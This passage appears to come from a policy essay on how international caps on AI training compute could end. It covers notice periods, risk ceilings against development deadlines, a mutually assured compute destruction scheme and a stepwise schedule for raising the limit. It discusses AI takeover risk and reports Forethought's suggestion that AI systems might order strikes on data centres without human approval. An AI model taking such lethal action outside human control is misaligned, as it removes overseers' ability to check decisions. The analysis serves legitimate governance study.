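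The five-year deadline gives a lot of power to any government that wants to race, since it can refuse both the conditions and the extension. If the cap continued until everyone agreed to raise it, whichever government gained most from keeping it would have that power instead. Finke suggests that approval by a subset of members could be enough, but that subset would surely have to include both the United States and China.

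### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a site for them. Members would need to be free of the agreement in time to stay ahead. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free when it finished. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about 28% had shorter notice periods.

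This calculation assumes that a run at the limit needs a frontier data centre. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a thousand H100s about a month, and an outsider could put those in an existing building. By the same reasoning, the notice period for a cap that low should be a few weeks. But the remaining members need warning when a rival leaves, which favours a longer period. Four months would cover the restart delays of one or two months that Gan considers, but not a long reconstruction of data centres. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country could develop frontier AI.

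### A limit on risk or a limit on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan also asks what governments can promise when they do not know how productive safety research is. The lab in that model must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and meet a deadline that lets no capability milestone slip by more than 12 months. The deadline limits how much of its lead a country gives up, not how long a cap lasts, but the conflict between the two promises also affects how a cap should end.

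The model measures danger as a hazard rate. Without any safety research, the most capable model in the scenario has a rate of 2.82 a month, at which a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for all companies together. Safety research must therefore reduce the danger 57-fold. If a lab puts all its compute into safety research, its knowledge lowers the logarithm of the hazard by 0.236 a month, so the shortest possible time is

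ln(2.82/0.0492)/0.236 = 17.2 months

At full speed the dangerous period lasts 18 months, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. The lab can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the central case assumes. That is a minimum, because a lab that devotes everything to safety makes no progress in capability. A lab that spends a year on safety research and then follows its original path of development needs 69%. Gan does not settle whether another policy would work if the figure were between 57% and 69%.

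If safety research turns out to be less productive than assumed, a lab cannot keep both its promised risk ceiling and its promised dates. In the simulation, a lab that keeps to the ceiling falls 12 months behind under the central assumption, 25 months if research is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Fixed shares of compute keep the dates but let the risk vary. If safety research achieved nothing at all, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares for customers and safety would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer with dangerous models.

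A condition for relaxing the cap, like the ceiling, protects against relaxing it too early but might not be met for decades. A fixed date, which resembles the compute shares, ensures that the cap ends but not that AI is safe by then. An agreement to keep the cap "until AI is safe, but for no more than five years" can guarantee both safety and the time limit only if there is evidence that safety research works fast enough. Gan's result therefore supports measuring how fast safety research works during the first years of a hold, before the parties commit to a condition.

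The central assumption is fitted to the AI Futures Project's guess that careful regulation would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%, so the 57% and 69% do not describe real laboratories. By simple arithmetic, a ceiling on the danger of 0.0492 a month, kept for 30 months, still permits a total probability of catastrophe of up to 77%. The simulated risk is much lower because the danger stays below the ceiling most of the time, but a condition for relaxing the cap would protect better if it limited the total risk over the whole period.

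### When the end is sudden

Agreements can also end without a plan. AI Impacts lists several ways a national cap could end like this. A government might let it expire, repeal it because opinion has changed or a rival has made a breakthrough, or lose a court case over it.

Finke warns that if a cap has a known expiry date, developers who do not expect a renewal would spend the last part of the term preparing for the restart and lobbying against an extension. They could stockpile data, build sites and test methods in small runs. Navies made similar preparations in the 1930s. Britain, the United States and Japan had agreed to start no new battleships before the end of 1936, and Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Japanese designers were soon working on the Yamato, which was almost twice the treaty's maximum size. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937,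 the first day it was allowed to.

Plan A would create a much larger overhang than an ordinary cap because it stops improvements in methods from about 2030 but lets the stock of chips grow. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that compute would be about 100 times as large by 2033 and 10,000 times as large by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If research speed instead rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. A violator could also immediately use every published method that the parties had banned.

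The AI Futures Project recognises this danger and says it led to the idea of mutually assured compute destruction. Under this scheme, according to Forethought, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. If China discovered that the United States had broken the agreement, it would withhold the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China.

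### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

The name recalls nuclear deterrence, in which fear of retaliation stops a state from striking first. But Forethought points out that under Plan A, the same fear could stop a government from punishing a violation, because the violator would destroy that government's data centres in return.

A government gains by striking when q × s × L > K. To use invented numbers, suppose China is 95% sure of an American violation (q), destruction would prevent 80% of the harm (s), and China would lose 100 if the United States succeeded (L). Destruction is then worth 76 to China. If the loss of its own data centres (K) is 20, China carries out the threat, but if its economy has come to depend on them and K is 80, it does not. K would certainly rise as AI spread through the economy. Forethought adds that the parties would also have to destroy chip factories and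 robots, since a violator could otherwise rebuild quickly. By then, these could make up most of the physical economy.

Destruction could also prevent a smaller share of the harm. A violator might copy its new model and methods elsewhere before the attack, and would then start rebuilding with a lead. Some chips would survive in storage, where Plan A keeps each country's share at its level before the agreement, so mutual destruction would raise the American advantage in compute from less than two to one in 2040 to ten to one. China would therefore worsen its own position by punishing an American violation. It might also worry that the United States would invent a Chinese violation to regain its old advantage.

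A government may also act too slowly. If an intelligence explosion takes a day, a government that deliberates for three days is too late. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could eventually make the decision and bomb the data centres without human approval. But monitoring would probably produce some false mismatches every day, so an automatic system would have to wait for better evidence, which would bring back the delay it is meant to avoid.

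The threat is therefore most credible in the first years, when governments depend less on AI and have more time to decide. As the stock of chips grows, the threat becomes less credible while the agreement depends on it more. Friedman objects more generally, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that monitoring can detect violations but cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as leaders, technology and relative power change.

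Forethought leans towards freezing chips and letting methods improve slowly. This keeps the overhang small, and governments could add chips later much more easily than they could persuade owners to destroy them. The approach has two drawbacks. Larger models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that reason in a form humans can't read, and improved methods can leak to secret projects. Nobody can take back a method once it has leaked, so this route is less reversible than it first appears.

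### Raising the limit in steps

Both Finke and AI Impacts favour raising the cap gradually over simply ending it. Neither works out a schedule, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has no real decision procedures either. The following sequence is one possible schedule after the three-year halt in the first example, with chip buying and research unrestricted.

1. Inspectors count the chips again and the parties freeze the stock, so that the overhang stops growing.
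2. The first new run is much smaller than the last one before the halt. If methods have become 27 times as efficient, a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP should match Grok 4, which took 5 × 10^26. If they have improved sixfold a year, 2 × 10^24 is enough. Regulators would not know which is right, so they would start at the lower figure.
3. Evaluators test the new model before anyone trains a larger one. The result also shows how much methods have really improved, and the regulators correct the schedule.
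4. If the model meets the agreed safety conditions, the limit doubles. Otherwise it stays where it is, and the parties may withdraw the model.
5. The parties repeat the test and the decision every six months.

With methods still improving threefold a year, each doubling would raise effective compute about 3.5-fold, slightly less than it would grow in six months without a cap. A more cautious schedule could double the cap once a year. The next table shows how long it would take, starting from a cap of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, for chip supply to replace the cap as the limit on the largest run.

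| Yearly increase in the limit | Chip stock frozen | Chip stock growing 2.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8.2 years | Never |
| Fourfold | 4.1 years | 9.5 years |
| Fivefold | 3.5 years | 6.9 years |

Relaxing the cap could therefore take longer than the halt itself. If developers kept buying chips, a slow schedule would never use up the overhang, so the parties would have to keep the freeze on chips until near the end of the schedule.

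They could also hold the limit for longer at some steps than at others. Gan calculates when a 12-month pause would help most in the 18-month dangerous period. Under the central assumptions, the best time is the beginning. If stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early loses its value later, the best time is just after month nine. Even then, waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%, which is little reason to hurry through the early steps to save time for the later ones.

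The last steps may be the hardest to agree on. If China's AI compute stayed at about a ninth of America's and the cap rose fourfold a year, it would stop restricting Chinese developers after about two and a half years. For the next year and a half, each increase would help only American developers, and China would have good reason to refuse it. Plan A reduces this problem by letting China nearly catch up in chips, but Forethought considers that catch-up one of the plan's main dangers.
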